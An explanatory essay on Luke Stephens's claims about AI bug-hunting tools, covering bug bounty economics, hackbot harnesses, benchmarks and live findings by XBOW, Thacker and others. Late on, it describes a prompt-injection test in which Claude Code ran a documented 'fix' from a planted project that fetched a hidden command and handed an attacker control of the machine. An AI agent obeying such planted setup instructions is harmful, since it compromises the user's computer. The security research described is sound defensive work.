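# Luke Stephens (hakluke) on what AI hacking tools can and cannot yet do

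## Luke Stephens, bug bounties and AI hacking tools

Luke Stephens, who goes by hakluke online, is an Australian penetration tester, someone organisations hire to break into their systems and explain how he did it. He also hunts for bug bounties, the rewards organisations pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, and he founded two security businesses. In mid-2026 he published an essay, "Are bug bounties cooked?", about AI's effect on the trade. He has submitted bug reports as a hunter, handled appeals from hunters who disputed decisions on their reports, and sold security tests to companies.

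Stephens started as a developer and "ended up landing in penetration testing", according to his interview in Detectify's *Meet a Hacker Hero* (2021). On one job he found a way to control heavy machinery in a factory. In March 2020 he joined Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounty programmes for other organisations, as its manager of training and quality assurance. He wrote in his announcement that he had spent significant time hunting bugs over the previous couple of years, and that waiting for someone to check a report was one of a hunter's biggest frustrations. His new job included overseeing the technical side of appeals and pushing for faster checking. By September 2021 he had resigned to start Haksec, a penetration testing consultancy, and in February 2022 he started HackerContent, a marketing agency for security companies. In a later interview in *SecurityStories*, by the security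 researcher Harsh Bothra, he said that running the two businesses took up most of his time. He still called himself a pentester and a hunter, but he also sees the market as a business owner.

Many hunters probably know him through his free tools. The best known is *hakrawler*, which crawls a website and lists the addresses it finds. Kali Linux, an operating system that penetration testers commonly use, offers it as a package. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, shows that it has about 5,000 GitHub stars. The index also shows it in several collections of bounty tools, although one now lists it as inactive.

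### How a bug bounty pays

Suppose an online shop runs a bounty programme through a platform such as Bugcrowd or HackerOne. The shop publishes a brief listing which of its systems hunters may test. A hunter creates an account, opens one of her invoices, changes the number in the web address and sees another customer's invoice. She reports the bug. Salesforce's *Achieve Success with Your Vulnerability Report*, for example, asks for the address of the bug, the steps to reproduce it and a summary of the harm it could do to the business.

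Her report then goes to triage, where someone checks whether the reported flaw is real, new and serious. On programmes that HackerOne manages, its own analysts do this first. One of them explains in HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side* that the team removes reports that are duplicates, not applicable or merely informative, and passes the valid ones to the customer. In early 2025, HackerOne (2025) reported that its analysts were consistently using Hai, the company's AI assistant, to summarise incoming reports. The company also expected Hai to make and justify many of the decisions to close invalid and duplicate reports.

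The customer usually checks the report again. GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, a page in the software company's staff handbook, tells engineers to "trust but verify" HackerOne's validation. The engineers decide whether the report is in scope and whether it is a duplicate, score its severity, and file it with the developers who will fix the bug.

On Bugcrowd, our hunter gets paid when the programme's owner accepts her report as valid, so she doesn't have to wait for the fix. Bugcrowd's *Earning Cash Rewards* explains that the owner sets the amount with Bugcrowd's input, typically based on the bug's impact on the business and the going rate for bugs of that priority. Priorities run from P1, for critical bugs, to P5, for weaknesses that nobody can exploit.

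A report may earn nothing because the flaw lies outside the brief, the analyst cannot reproduce it, or the owner accepts the risk and leaves the flaw unfixed. A bad report can also lower the hunter's reputation. Under HackerOne's *Report States*, a resolved report adds seven points, one that shows no valid issue subtracts five, and spam subtracts ten.

The most galling outcome is a duplicate. If another hunter sent in the same invoice bug an hour earlier, the second report earns no cash, however well she wrote it. The same applies if the shop already knew about the flaw and had entered it in Bugcrowd's system. Bugcrowd does give 10 points for a duplicate of a critical bug, against 40 for the original. Because duplicates earn no cash, an AI tool that only finds familiar bugs sooner than people do can still take most of their income, without discovering anything they would have missed.

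How exposed bounty hunters are to AI depends on which bugs they rely on for income. lcamtuf, a security researcher who helped start Google's bounty programme, wrote in July 2025 that most people who make a living from bounties collect easy bugs worth $500 to $1,000 each rather than pursue those worth $10,000 or more. This is an insider's impression rather than a count, but if it is right, AI could disrupt bounty hunting well before it matches the best hunters.

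### The work on which people judge AI

Finding a bug involves several kinds of work, and a tool may be good at one and poor at the next.

Most tests begin with recon, in which the tester maps a target's domains, pages and services. In a typical example from the instructions for Stephens's own recon tool, hakrawler, one program lists all of Google's subdomains, a second keeps those that respond, and hakrawler crawls each of them. This gives the hunter a list of places to look for flaws but doesn't find any, and ordinary software has done it for years without AI.

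Cross-site scripting, or XSS, is a family of flaws that let an attacker run code in another person's browser. If an online shop displays customer reviews without cleaning them, an attacker can hide a script in a review, and it will run for everyone who reads that review. A tester can often check for this mechanically, by submitting a harmless script and seeing whether it runs.

Broken access control is harder to check in this way. PentesterLab's *Broken Access Control* defines it as a failure to properly enforce restrictions on what logged-in users may do. A standard case is the invoice bug described in StackHawk's *Broken Access Control*, where a request for invoice 1024 returns the user's own invoice and a request for 1025 returns a stranger's, because the server looks up the invoice number without checking who owns the invoice. Such flaws are common and serious, and the category ranks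 first in the 2025 edition of the OWASP Top Ten, a widely used list of security risks in web applications.

Stephens described this bug class in an October 2020 post for Bugcrowd, well before the current AI tools existed. The post imagines a web address that returns a user's details. Strangers should see only a name and a picture, ordinary users should also see a biography and recent posts, and only administrators should see home addresses and emails. A developer forgets the restriction, so anyone can read every home address. Stephens then described three automated checks that would all miss the mistake. The functional tests pass because the necessary data comes back and no test checks for extra data. The scan of the source code tries 500 types of vulnerability but has no information about which roles the application is supposed to have. The scan of the running application lacks the same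 information, and without knowing who should see what, it can't distinguish the leak from a normal response.

The post ended with a pitch for Bugcrowd's human testers, so he had a reason to stress what scanners could not do, but the technical point is still sound. A fair test for newer tools is therefore whether a language model can work out the intended permissions from the application itself.

Business logic flaws demand even more of this understanding. The code runs as written, but the rule is at fault, as when a customer can use a discount code twice. O'Reilly's *Business Logic Vulnerabilities*, a chapter of a textbook on web security, illustrates business rules with an airline that lets passengers cancel only if more than 24 hours remain before the booking. An attacker looks for a sequence of permitted steps that gets round the rule. MITRE's *Business Logic Errors*, an entry in a public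 catalogue of software weaknesses, notes that such errors can be hard to find automatically because they typically involve legitimate use of the application.

A chain combines several weaknesses into an attack more serious than any of them alone. The July 2026 issue of the security newsletter tl;dr sec, *Harnessing Harnesses, Generate Decoy Environments, Bug Bounty Singularity*, reports a chain that the bug bounty hunters Joseph Thacker and JD found with their own AI agent. It began with a leaked key to a Google service and ended with "Super Admin" control over roughly 60,000 users of an internal Google portal.

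A novel bug is one for which no one has yet written down a pattern. Stephens's first bounty report shows how quickly such bugs stop being novel. He reported a subdomain takeover, in which a company's web address still points to a cloud service the company has stopped using, and an outsider claims the abandoned spot. The first person to notice that this was possible had found something new, but later hunters could search for it using a known pattern. Stephens told Detectify that the variety he reported, on Amazon's CloudFront service, is no longer possible. A tool that knows every existing pattern may still be unable to find a new kind of bug.

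### Assistants, hackbots and harnesses

Hunters use AI in two ways. In the first, a person runs the hunt and asks a model for help, perhaps to write a script, adapt an attack to get past a filter, or draft the report. In the second, the person names a target and an AI agent does the hunting. Thacker, in *The Rise of Autonomous Hackbots in Cybersecurity*, calls the second kind of tool a hackbot and defines it as one "designed to autonomously identify and exploit vulnerabilities". A conventional scanner also works unattended, but Thacker considers it much more rigid because it cannot adapt to the application it is testing. Thacker has a stake in the subject, having joined Ethiack, a company that sells automated security testing.

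A language model by itself only produces text, so a hackbot needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, login sessions and checks. With the invoice bug, the model reads a page and proposes a request for invoice 1025. The harness sends the request from the right account, returns the server's answer to the model and records what happened. Ideally, it then repeats the attack between two test accounts to confirm that the second invoice belongs to someone else.

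tl;dr sec summarises a survey of harnesses by the security researcher Andy Gill, who describes them as controlling everything around the model, from its inputs and prompts to the checks that a finding must pass. His template splits the job into five stages: recon, hunting, validation, tracing and reporting. It reserves expensive models for validation and uses cheaper ones for classification and summaries. Each stage passes structured results to the next instead of sharing one long conversation, and Gill strictly limits how much text a model gets at a time.

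Thacker and JD's hackbot shows how much these details matter. At one point it used 80% of its tokens, the units of text AI companies use to measure and charge for model use, to log in and stay logged in. The two hunters improved the bot most by giving it a real browser on a physical machine, because it couldn't reach the critical bugs without logging in. They also built a second bot solely to disprove the first one's findings, which cut the share of false alarms from 80% to 60%.

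That is real progress, but false alarms still outnumber bugs. A person or a program has to filter them out before they reach a triage team, so autonomy is a matter of degree. A test of a hackbot therefore measures the harness as well as the model. A poor result may occur because the model cannot reason about permissions, or merely because it got logged out.

### His commercial interests

Stephens earns money from several parts of the industry he writes about. HackerContent sells content marketing and social media management to security organisations, according to its Product Hunt launch page, *HackerContent* (2022). In October 2025 Stephens wrote that the agency had helped produce HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report*, which covers the market HackerOne serves. He used to work for Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne. He has also been a security researcher for Detectify, according to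 his Dark Reading author page, *Luke Stephens (aka Hakluke)*.

According to tl;dr sec's *Autonomous Vulnerability Hunting, GuardDog 3.0, Are Bug Bounties Cooked?*, whose writer works at OpenAI, Stephens discusses both bounty platforms in his 2026 essay and cites Detectify as an example of hunters' automation growing into a company. He also names three startups that sell AI hacking tools: XBOW, Ethiack and Penligent. Such companies are natural customers for a security marketing agency, but it is unclear whether any of the three has hired HackerContent.

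Stephens has some reason to predict that bounties will survive, because his agency has worked on the flagship report of HackerOne, which needs organisations to keep paying for them. But he also founded Haksec, which sells penetration tests, so he gains little by announcing that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can now find critical bugs. His optimism about bounties therefore needs more outside support than his admission about AI does.

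## What Stephens has said about AI and finding vulnerabilities

Stephens's fullest known statement on AI is his essay "Are bug bounties cooked?", and his answer is no. The account below is based on the two-paragraph summary that tl;dr sec ran in July 2026, not the essay itself, so the wording is the newsletter's. This matters most where a claim depends on a single word, such as "anyone".

Stephens argues that AI has made critical bugs much easier to find and that payouts have fallen as a result. He worries that the cost of AI will keep newcomers out, but not that bounty platforms will use AI to compete with hunters. He advises hunters to turn their tools into companies and to use AI on kinds of bugs that nobody else has examined.

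### Critical bugs on a subscription

His first claim is that finding critical bugs used to take years of intuition and knowledge of the target, and that anyone who subscribes to a frontier model (one of the most capable models available at the time) can now find the same bugs. Intuition is something like the hunch that makes a hunter try changing an invoice number. Knowledge of the target comes from using the same shop for months and learning, for example, that its old mobile app still connects to a server nobody has updated.

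"Critical" describes how much harm a bug can do, not how hard it is to find. The leak of home addresses in Stephens's 2020 post would be serious for any company, but anyone with a web browser could exploit it. AI could therefore find many critical bugs and still miss the ones that depend on an odd business rule or a long chain. Stephens's claim is much easier to defend if he means many critical bugs rather than all of them.

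The work of Andy Gill, the researcher who surveyed harnesses, supports about half of the claim. Since early 2026 Gill has been building his own system for finding bugs with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to the same issue of tl;dr sec, its findings include two flaws in the Go programming language's standard library and one in a computer maker's software that led to the highest level of control over a Windows machine.

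Gill did this on a subscription, as Stephens would predict, but he also gave the model more than 300 tools, spread across five virtual machines. Some take compiled programs apart, and others feed them large amounts of malformed input to make them crash. Each finding must then pass through a "hallucination bin", which checks that a working exploit succeeds again on a clean machine, that the crash is exploitable, and that an ordinary user can trigger it. Someone who buys the same subscription and simply asks for critical bugs gets none of this, so "anyone" is probably too strong, at least for targets like Gill's.

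Knowledge of the target may also still matter. PentesterLab (2026), which teaches web security, describes Security Context, a tool that analyzes a project's past vulnerabilities and fixes and gives that history to an AI agent. For Rails, a popular framework for building websites, the tool lists recurring weak areas and places where variants of old bugs may survive. PentesterLab says agents are "currently missing" this kind of context because developers tell them how to run the tests but rarely how attackers have broken the application before.

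This partly supports Stephens's view, because the agents still lack something an experienced hunter has, and partly weakens it, because a program can now supply some of what they lack. But Security Context needs the project's code and its history of fixes. A hunter who attacks a shop from the outside usually has neither, so she still has to learn the target by using it.

### More bugs for the same buyers

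From this Stephens draws a simple market argument: the supply of bugs is up, demand isn't, and payouts are down.

"Payouts are down" could mean that companies offer less for each bug, that the average hunter earns less, or that companies spend less in total. These don't always happen together. Suppose the online shop pays $1,000 for its invoice bug. If two hunters find it and each is equally likely to be first, each earns $500 on average. If AI helps ten hunters find it, that average falls to $100, even though the shop still pays $1,000. Stephens's argument works well for hunters' incomes, because duplicates earn nothing, but it is less certain for the price of a bug, which the programme's owner sets.

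The premise that demand stays flat also needs some defence. A company only needs to hear about each bug once, and its developers can only fix so many at a time, so demand may have a limit. But if anyone with a subscription can find critical bugs, so can criminals. A bug that a company could once leave unfixed for a year becomes more dangerous, and the company may be willing to pay more to hear about it first.

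People who find bugs can also publish them instead of reporting them privately. The same issue of tl;dr sec describes Exploitarium, an archive in which an anonymous researcher published more than 130 exploits and write-ups for software including Docker, VLC and 7-Zip, without telling the makers. The newsletter's writer suspects there may be more of these releases as more people become able to find serious bugs. Low payouts could add to them by giving finders less reason to report privately. More public releases might eventually push companies to pay more, although nothing in the newsletter connects this archive to bounty prices.

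### Why the platforms don't worry him

Some hunters fear that HackerOne and Bugcrowd will train AI on the reports hunters submit. A good report explains step by step how to find a bug, so a large collection of them would be useful training material. Another fear is "pre-cleaning", in which a platform would use its own AI to find a customer's bugs before hunters could look.

Stephens answers that hunters already have many competitors of this kind, and a platform would be one more. Companies' internal security teams use AI, the top hunters run their own automation, and startups such as XBOW sell AI hacking tools.

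This is the least convincing part of the essay. A platform is in a different position from a startup because it receives reports that nobody else can read, and on many programmes its staff decide which reports are valid. If it trained a model on those reports, hunters would be helping to build their own competitor. A hunter can't do much about XBOW, but she might reasonably object to a platform using her reports this way. The founder of Intigriti, another bounty platform, wrote in May 2026 that the best hackers use AI rather than fear it, but that they do fear platforms quietly replacing them. He has an interest in presenting Intigriti as the platform that won't, but he evidently thinks the worry is common enough to address.

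The strength of the existing competition also matters. XBOW announced that its AI had reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard. The LessWrong post *be skeptical of milestone announcements by young ai startups* points out that the leaderboard measured reputation, which depends on how many bugs a hunter reports and how many the programmes accept. XBOW had earned less than $40,000 since opening its account in February 2024, so it had taken very little money from other hunters at that point. Hunters coped with that competition, but this doesn't show how they would cope with a platform that found most of the easy bugs before they started looking.

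Stephens has inside knowledge of the platforms, but his agency's work for HackerOne gives him a reason to be lenient toward them. The argument is weak whoever makes it, because hunters who already have competitors could still be harmed by another one.

### The cost of tokens

Top bug bounty hunters now spend hundreds to thousands a month, presumably in dollars, on tokens for frontier models. Stephens fears that if competing comes to require that much spending, bug bounties will no longer be open to talented hackers wherever they live.

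The cost of tokens is a minor expense for an established hunter but a serious obstacle for a beginner, who finds lower-paying bugs and loses more of them to people who reported them first. For a rough estimate, take a hunter who spends $1,000 a month on tokens and finds bugs worth $500 each, the low end of lcamtuf's range for easy bugs. She needs two paid reports a month to cover her tokens, or four valid reports if half turn out to be duplicates. A hunter who finds a single $10,000 bug has covered ten months of tokens.

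Experience may widen the gap. Gill's system keeps a searchable record of past crashes, findings and defences, so later searches skip approaches that failed. By the twentieth search, each finding costs a fraction of what it did in the first, on the same subscription. This suggests that costs can fall a long way without any change in token prices. But a newcomer starts with an empty record and pays the higher cost when she can least afford it.

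Some people don't face the problem. The issue of tl;dr sec that summarises the essay opens with a job advert offering "infinite tokens" on the newsletter writer's team at OpenAI.

This worry can be reconciled with Stephens's first claim, that a subscription is enough to find critical bugs, if hunters must spend thousands to find those bugs first. They would then have a reason to keep outspending each other even when a cheaper setup would have found the same flaw an hour later. On this reading, bounties become harder to win even though AI makes bugs easier to find. Stephens fears that heavy spending may become necessary, but he doesn't appear to think it already is.

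### His advice to hunters

Stephens recommends following the hunters who turned their automation into companies. His examples are Shubs at Assetnote, Rishiraj Sharma and Sandeep Singh at ProjectDiscovery, Frans Rosén at Detectify and Roni Carta at Lupin.

These examples are encouraging, but they don't show how many hunters tried to start companies and failed. Few hunters can become founders if each company needs its own customers. The advice is also slightly odd coming from someone defending bug bounties. A hunter who starts a company may do very well, but she has stopped depending on bounties, as Stephens did when he set up his two businesses.

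His other recommendation fits the argument better. If AI makes known bugs common and easy to find, hunters should use it to look for bug classes that others haven't examined, where duplicates are likely to be rarer.

The same issue of tl;dr sec has a good example of new territory. Andre Hall and Miller Engelbrecht, of the security group 0DIN, built a public code project with nothing malicious in it. When Claude Code tried to set up the project, it hit an error and followed the documented fix. The fix ran a script that fetched a hidden command from an internet address record, and the command gave the attacker control of the computer. Reading every line of the project would not have revealed the command, because it was stored elsewhere. The newsletter's writer adds that the result is less interesting if the researchers had switched off Claude's permission checks, and he couldn't tell from their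 post whether they had.

This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. This class of bug barely existed before people started giving language models access to their files and accounts, and hunters have moved into it quickly. EC-Council University's *AI Bug Bounties* cites HackerOne's 2025 report for a 540% rise in prompt injection reports. The rise may have started from a small base, but it still suggests that hunters soon crowd into a new bug class, so one who follows this advice would have to keep finding new classes.

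Another difficulty with using AI to look for vulnerabilities is that, as HackerOne's chief executive Kara Sprague argues, hunters who all use the same frontier models will have the same blind spots. *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (Sprague, 2026) presents this as a reason to keep paying people, a conclusion in which HackerOne has a commercial interest. But if she is right, asking a popular model for an unexamined bug class may well produce the same suggestions that everyone else gets. Hunters would have to come up with the original idea themselves and use the model to search.

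### Why companies would keep paying

Stephens's claims explain how some hunters might survive, but not why companies would keep running bounty programmes. His first claim gives companies a reason to stop. If anyone with a subscription can find critical bugs, the online shop can buy a subscription too, run the model on its own code and fix what it finds before a hunter sees it. The shop also has advantages an outsider lacks, including the source code and a list of what each user should be allowed to do.

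One possible reply is that with a bounty, the shop pays only for results, while the hunters pay for the searches that find nothing. This becomes a better deal for the shop as tokens get more expensive for hunters. Another reply, which is Sprague's point, is that outsiders may try things the shop's own staff would never think of. Neither reply appears in tl;dr sec's summary, though Stephens may make them in the full essay.

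The word "cooked" is imprecise here, because bug bounties could survive as a way for companies to buy security even if most hunters could no longer earn a living from them. Stephens's claims about supply and token costs both point towards that outcome. His "no" is therefore more plausible as a prediction about the programmes than as reassurance for the people who depend on them.

### What he hasn't addressed

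There is no known dated statement by Stephens on how well AI does recon, which bug classes it finds or misses, or whether it can handle business logic flaws, chain bugs, discover novel ones or cope with missing context. He may have discussed these topics on social media or in talks. Many other hunters have opinions on them, but he may not share their views.

There is also no good evidence that Stephens has changed his mind. His 2026 claim that a subscription puts critical bugs within reach doesn't contradict his 2020 post on access control, which was about conventional tests and scanners and doesn't mention language models. He could still believe everything in that post and also think that a language model can often work out who should see what. Showing that he changed his mind would require an earlier statement from him about language models.

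## What tests and live use show about the bugs AI finds and misses

Controlled tests and live results are the two ways to check Stephens's claim that anyone with a subscription can find critical bugs. In a controlled test, the tester knows about a bug and sees whether the model can find it without being given the answer. This shows which bugs the model misses as well as which it finds, but the bugs may be easier than those left on a company's live site. Live results come from real targets, but nobody knows how many bugs the AI missed, and hunters have little reason to write about the weeks when they found nothing.

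### Whether the model reads the right file

The security researcher Eddie Zhang's test case was a flaw in phpIPAM, a web application for tracking network addresses, that let some logged-in users make the server run files it shouldn't. The test was unusually clean because nobody had published anything about the flaw, so no model could have learned the answer in training. According to PentesterLab, the conventional code scanner Semgrep missed it, as did Strix, an open-source hacking agent that worked alone for almost 12 hours and used 60 million tokens. Frontier models found it on only some attempts, while a model running on local hardware found it every time.

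The local model's harness took it through the code one file at a time, and almost every model identified the flaw once it reached the right file, so the local model wasn't necessarily smarter. The full review used 120 million tokens, twice as many as Strix used.

A tester at the security consultancy Include Security ran into the same problem with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In *Web App Pentesting in the AI Era* (2026), he reports that the model could clearly find vulnerabilities, but with the simplest prompts it stopped before finding all the straightforward ones. He took inspiration from a loop by the researcher Nicholas Carlini that prompts the model to review each file separately. So when a subscriber asks for critical bugs and gets none, the model may be capable of finding them but never have opened the relevant file.

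Zhang's trial is weaker evidence about critical bugs. MITRE's *PHPIPAM Authenticated LFI* (2026), the public record of the flaw, gives it a severity score of only 2.3 out of 10. An attacker needs a login, and phpIPAM's default settings leave the vulnerable interface off. More impressively, the harness next found a previously unknown flaw in another program, myVesta, within eight hours. That flaw let a logged-in user run commands on the server.

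Tests with more bugs give a better idea of how much models miss. *DeepsecBench*, from the web hosting company Vercel, uses a codebase with 231 known flaws, which Vercel keeps secret so that nobody can train a model on the answers. The best run found 30.7% of them, and 20 of the 25 runs found less than 20%. The top score was higher on the scanner company Semgrep's own benchmark, described in *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*. Claude Opus 5 found 58.8% of the flaws, and about three-quarters of what it reported was real. Opus 4.8 found only 14.3%, less than the older Opus 4.7.

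A company should worry about a reviewer that misses 40% of its flaws, but a bug hunter can accept this because she gets paid for what she finds, and one critical bug can make up for a bad month. These scores are therefore compatible with the weaker reading of Stephens's claim, that subscribers can find many critical bugs but not all of them.

Whether a model finds a bug also depends partly on luck. Aikido, which sells security software, ran ten models three times each against 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. PentesterLab (2026) reports that pooling the three runs substantially improved coverage for most models, since one run might find a bug on a path that another never followed. If each run had a 30% chance of finding a particular bug, three independent runs would have about a 66% chance of finding it at least once. The real gain is probably smaller because runs of the same model tend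 to miss the same bugs. Each extra run also produces more false alarms to check. Some of the newer models may have seen the disclosed bugs in training.

### From suspicion to proof

Zhang's models could read phpIPAM's source code. A bug hunter testing an online shop from the outside usually can't read its code, and she has to show that her attack works.

The bounty platform YesWeHack tested this with two practice labs, using Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The tester didn't tell the model what kind of bug each lab contained. The first lab had a form of cross-site scripting in code the browser downloads, so the model could read it. The model spotted the faulty code within seconds and wrote an attack, but acted as if sending it was enough. It then repeated the same failed approach for almost 20 minutes without checking what had gone wrong.

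The second lab contained a request smuggling flaw, in which two servers disagree about where one web request ends and the next begins. The model couldn't see the server's code. In 34 minutes, it mapped the site, tried two types of bug that are more common, and identified the right one and a way to exploit it. The tester then carried out the attack by hand and captured another user's login session.

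YesWeHack concludes that the model is good at recon and discovery but falls short at proving exploits. The first lab supports this, although part of the difficulty was a button that exists only in the lab. The model came closer to succeeding in the second, where its plan worked when a person followed it. Two labs are too few to establish a failure rate. Opus 4.8 also did badly on Semgrep's benchmark, so a stronger model might well have finished both labs. PortSwigger offers these labs to the public as training exercises, so the model may have seen solutions to them, which would make its discoveries look better than they were.

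Casey Ellis, Bugcrowd's founder, says in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that AI hacking agents tend to find bugs that are easy to test for and easy for a program to confirm. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, put his system's false-positive rate at between 0 and 10%, depending on the type of bug. The rate for Thacker and JD's hackbot was 60%, but the two systems were not looking for the same mix of bugs.

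### What hackbots have found on live sites

XBOW was the first hackbot to become famous for its live results. HackerOne's *Welcome, Hackbots* quotes the company's early figures of 65 reports, including 20 critical findings, and 11th place in the US. These are XBOW's own counts of its submissions, so they don't show how many programmes agreed the bugs were critical. After XBOW topped the US leaderboard, Nico Waisman, the company's head of security, announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* (2025) that it had also come first worldwide for the second quarter. He wrote that this proved an AI could "perform at the highest level of security research".

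The ranking is poor evidence for that, because it measured reputation and XBOW had earned little money. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins told CyberScoop that XBOW had solved many bugs, but that its score of around 17 reflected a focus on low and medium severity. De Moor denied that XBOW found only simple bugs. In *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, Prins told customers that hackbots in general were getting better at finding low- and medium-severity issues, and advised customers to make sure their rewards matched their business priorities.

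XBOW also had plenty of human help. Its staff curated the rules of the bounty programmes, built a system for picking promising targets and checked findings before submission, as HackerOne required. XBOW did the hunting itself, but with this support its success shows what a funded company could do with an AI in 2025 rather than what one subscriber could do.

The results from 2026 are much stronger. Thacker had earlier guessed that hackbots could find "maybe" 1% of the vulnerabilities on a well-defended live application, most of them simple, single-step bugs. Thacker and JD (2026) reported 126 findings from their hackbot in the first half of the year, with 49 rated critical and 39 high. One exposed the personal details of Western Union customers to people who hadn't logged in. Many others were broken access control, the bug class that the scanners in Stephens's 2020 example could not detect.

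Of the 126 findings, 77 were accepted or still in triage, 35 were duplicates, and programmes dismissed 14 as informative or not applicable. The two hunters count the first two groups as real, which gives a true-positive rate of 89%. That is a little generous, because some of the 77 are still under review. The rate also covers only the reports on their final list, and most of the bot's raw findings were false alarms. But even if many of the pending reports are rejected, the bot was far from a tool that mostly finds minor bugs.

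### Business logic flaws

Prins gave CyberScoop the usual reason for thinking that AI can't find business logic flaws, which is that it would have to understand what the application is for and the business around it. XBOW seemed to accept some of this division of labour between AI and human testers, as Waisman wrote that the tool freed people to work on "the application-specific bugs that matter most".

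Pedro Paniago, a security consultant at PwC Belgium, has since produced good evidence against the blanket version of this view. In Cyber Security Coalition's *Bug bounty hunter on the reality of autonomous AI hacking*, he describes using a bounty event to see how far AI could get while he avoided hacking by hand. Simply asking Claude Code to find vulnerabilities didn't work, so he gave it the event's scope, login credentials, security tools and a written version of his own method. In two weeks he submitted fourteen valid reports and finished top of the leaderboard. The findings included business logic flaws and ways to bypass payment.

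Paniago had never tested this target, so he didn't need the years of familiarity that Stephens says critical bugs used to take. He still had to know how to test a target, because the AI failed until he wrote down his method. This is his own account, and he doesn't break down the fourteen reports by bug class, so few of them may be logic flaws.

A model that can read the code may be able to work out some of the rules itself. PentesterLab (2026) describes a prompt from WorkOS, a company that makes login software, which treats security as a set of connections that must hold. For the invoice bug, the invoice, the customer and the customer's login should all belong together. The model looks for places where the code drops one of these connections or takes it from a different source. This approach could also catch the leak of home addresses in Stephens's example if the rest of the code shows who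 should see the addresses.

Models are less reliable when the code doesn't show what the business intended. A shop that lets customers combine two discount codes may have made a mistake or may be running a promotion. Paniago says that AI doesn't always distinguish intended behaviour from a vulnerability and often exaggerates severity. Okta, another login company, had similar trouble when it used models to search its own code. *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (Guillardoy and Nickels, 2026) reports that the models regularly overrated their findings, for example by treating code as open to the internet when it wasn't.

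AI can now find business logic flaws when someone gives it accounts and a method, but a person who understands the business still has to decide which findings are mistakes.

### Chains

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on a long simulated attack in which each step depends on earlier ones. Breunig (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that Anthropic's Mythos was the only model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, which cost $12,500 for Mythos. Models kept making progress as they used more tokens, so a failed run might have succeeded with a larger budget.

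In the same kind of test, AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 until the eleventh step and then stalled. The gap between downloadable and leading models was larger in this test than on narrower hacking tasks. A cheap model that finds single bugs well may therefore be a poor choice for a long chain of steps.

AI has also chained bugs together on live targets. In one of Paniago's later examples, it started with a payment bypass and combined several weaknesses until it could take over an account without the victim clicking on anything. Its ability to connect seemingly unrelated findings surprised him more than the bugs themselves. Thacker and JD's Google chain was more of a joint effort. The leaked key came from a collection Thacker had built during earlier research, the hunters and the AI worked through the middle of the chain together, and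 Claude Code found the last step.

Experts still seem to matter most when an exploit chain gets stuck. The security firm Calif used OpenAI's coding agent Codex while turning a limited foothold in WordPress into full control of a server. According to PentesterLab, Calif thinks that AI could greatly shorten work that might once have taken a skilled person weeks, but that someone still had to know which step should be possible next.

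AI can build chains, including serious ones, but Mythos's record of three in ten suggests that it can't yet do so reliably. The live examples don't show how many chains the AI started and abandoned.

### Novel bugs

Nobody had reported the flaw in myVesta before, but it was a command injection, which is an old bug class. AI clearly finds unreported bugs of known types, though finding a bug with no known pattern is a harder test.

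The best comparison comes from elttam, a security firm that studied Flowise, a tool for building AI agents. *Cruising for Shells in Flowise* (Jahnke, Alex and Jia, 2026) describes six ways the team found to run its own code on a Flowise server. Three got round fixes for earlier bugs, and the other three had no documented variants. The team compared its work with Claude's publicly available security review. Claude raised some real concerns, but the only way to run code that it reported was through an outdated component, and it missed the ways specific to Flowise.

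Claude was more useful after the researchers had found a bug. When they showed it one of theirs, it suggested a simpler way to exploit it and pointed out similar code elsewhere, although that code turned out to be safe. Jahnke and colleagues conclude that people working with AI consistently found subtler problems than AI did alone. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because it matched a standard review feature against specialists who had chosen to study one product in depth. A harness that kept Claude working through every file might have found more.

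James Kettle, a researcher known for discovering new web attacks, has tried using AI for research that is closer to inventing a bug class. PentesterLab says he split his work into stages, from generating ideas to following up on results, and looked at where AI helped. He noticed that giving a model more context can make it less creative, because it sticks too closely to known techniques. The background information that helps a hackbot with business logic may therefore hurt its search for something new.

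The evidence supports the usual view most strongly here. AI finds many unreported bugs and can contribute to original research, but in these examples people still chose the new research direction.

### What "anyone" would need

Several companies argue that the harness matters more than the model. Durnas makes this case for Aikido in *Move over, Mythos*, and AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* reports that eight small models all detected a FreeBSD bug that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. Both companies would benefit if customers believed that a frontier model wasn't enough. AISLE's test also started from bugs Anthropic had already found, and recognising a known bug is easier than searching an entire operating system for it. But Zhang's trial also supports their argument, and SRLabs, a security research company, found that a small model with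 well-designed prompts caught three real flaws that much larger models missed.

This mostly supports Stephens's claim, because people can share harnesses. Thacker and JD had to work out how to keep their bot working on a target for more than twenty minutes. Since they started, Claude Code and Codex have both added a mode for pursuing long-running goals, and free hacking agents such as Strix have appeared. A beginner can now download much of what the two hunters had to build, although Strix's failure on phpIPAM shows that downloading a harness doesn't guarantee a result.

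Okta let agents search its code alone and also paired them with people who knew the code. The pairs did best, partly because the experts could direct agents to risky areas and pursue leads that weren't yet vulnerabilities. Guillardoy and Nickels don't give separate counts for the two approaches, so the size of the advantage is unclear. Okta had early access to Mythos Preview and a special cyber version of GPT-5.5, models that ordinary subscribers did not have at the time. If experts still helped a lot with those models, a beginner using a weaker one would probably need expert help even more.

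In *AI's Impact on Software and Bug Bounty*, Thacker (2026) wrote in February that "anyone can build a hackbot right now". In July, he and JD wrote that it had become feasible for "any skilled hacker" to run one profitably. The July claim fits their own results better, because both men had found bugs and written detailed hacking instructions for Claude before they built the bot. A hunter evidently doesn't need to be a security professional, though, since JD works full time as a cardiologist.

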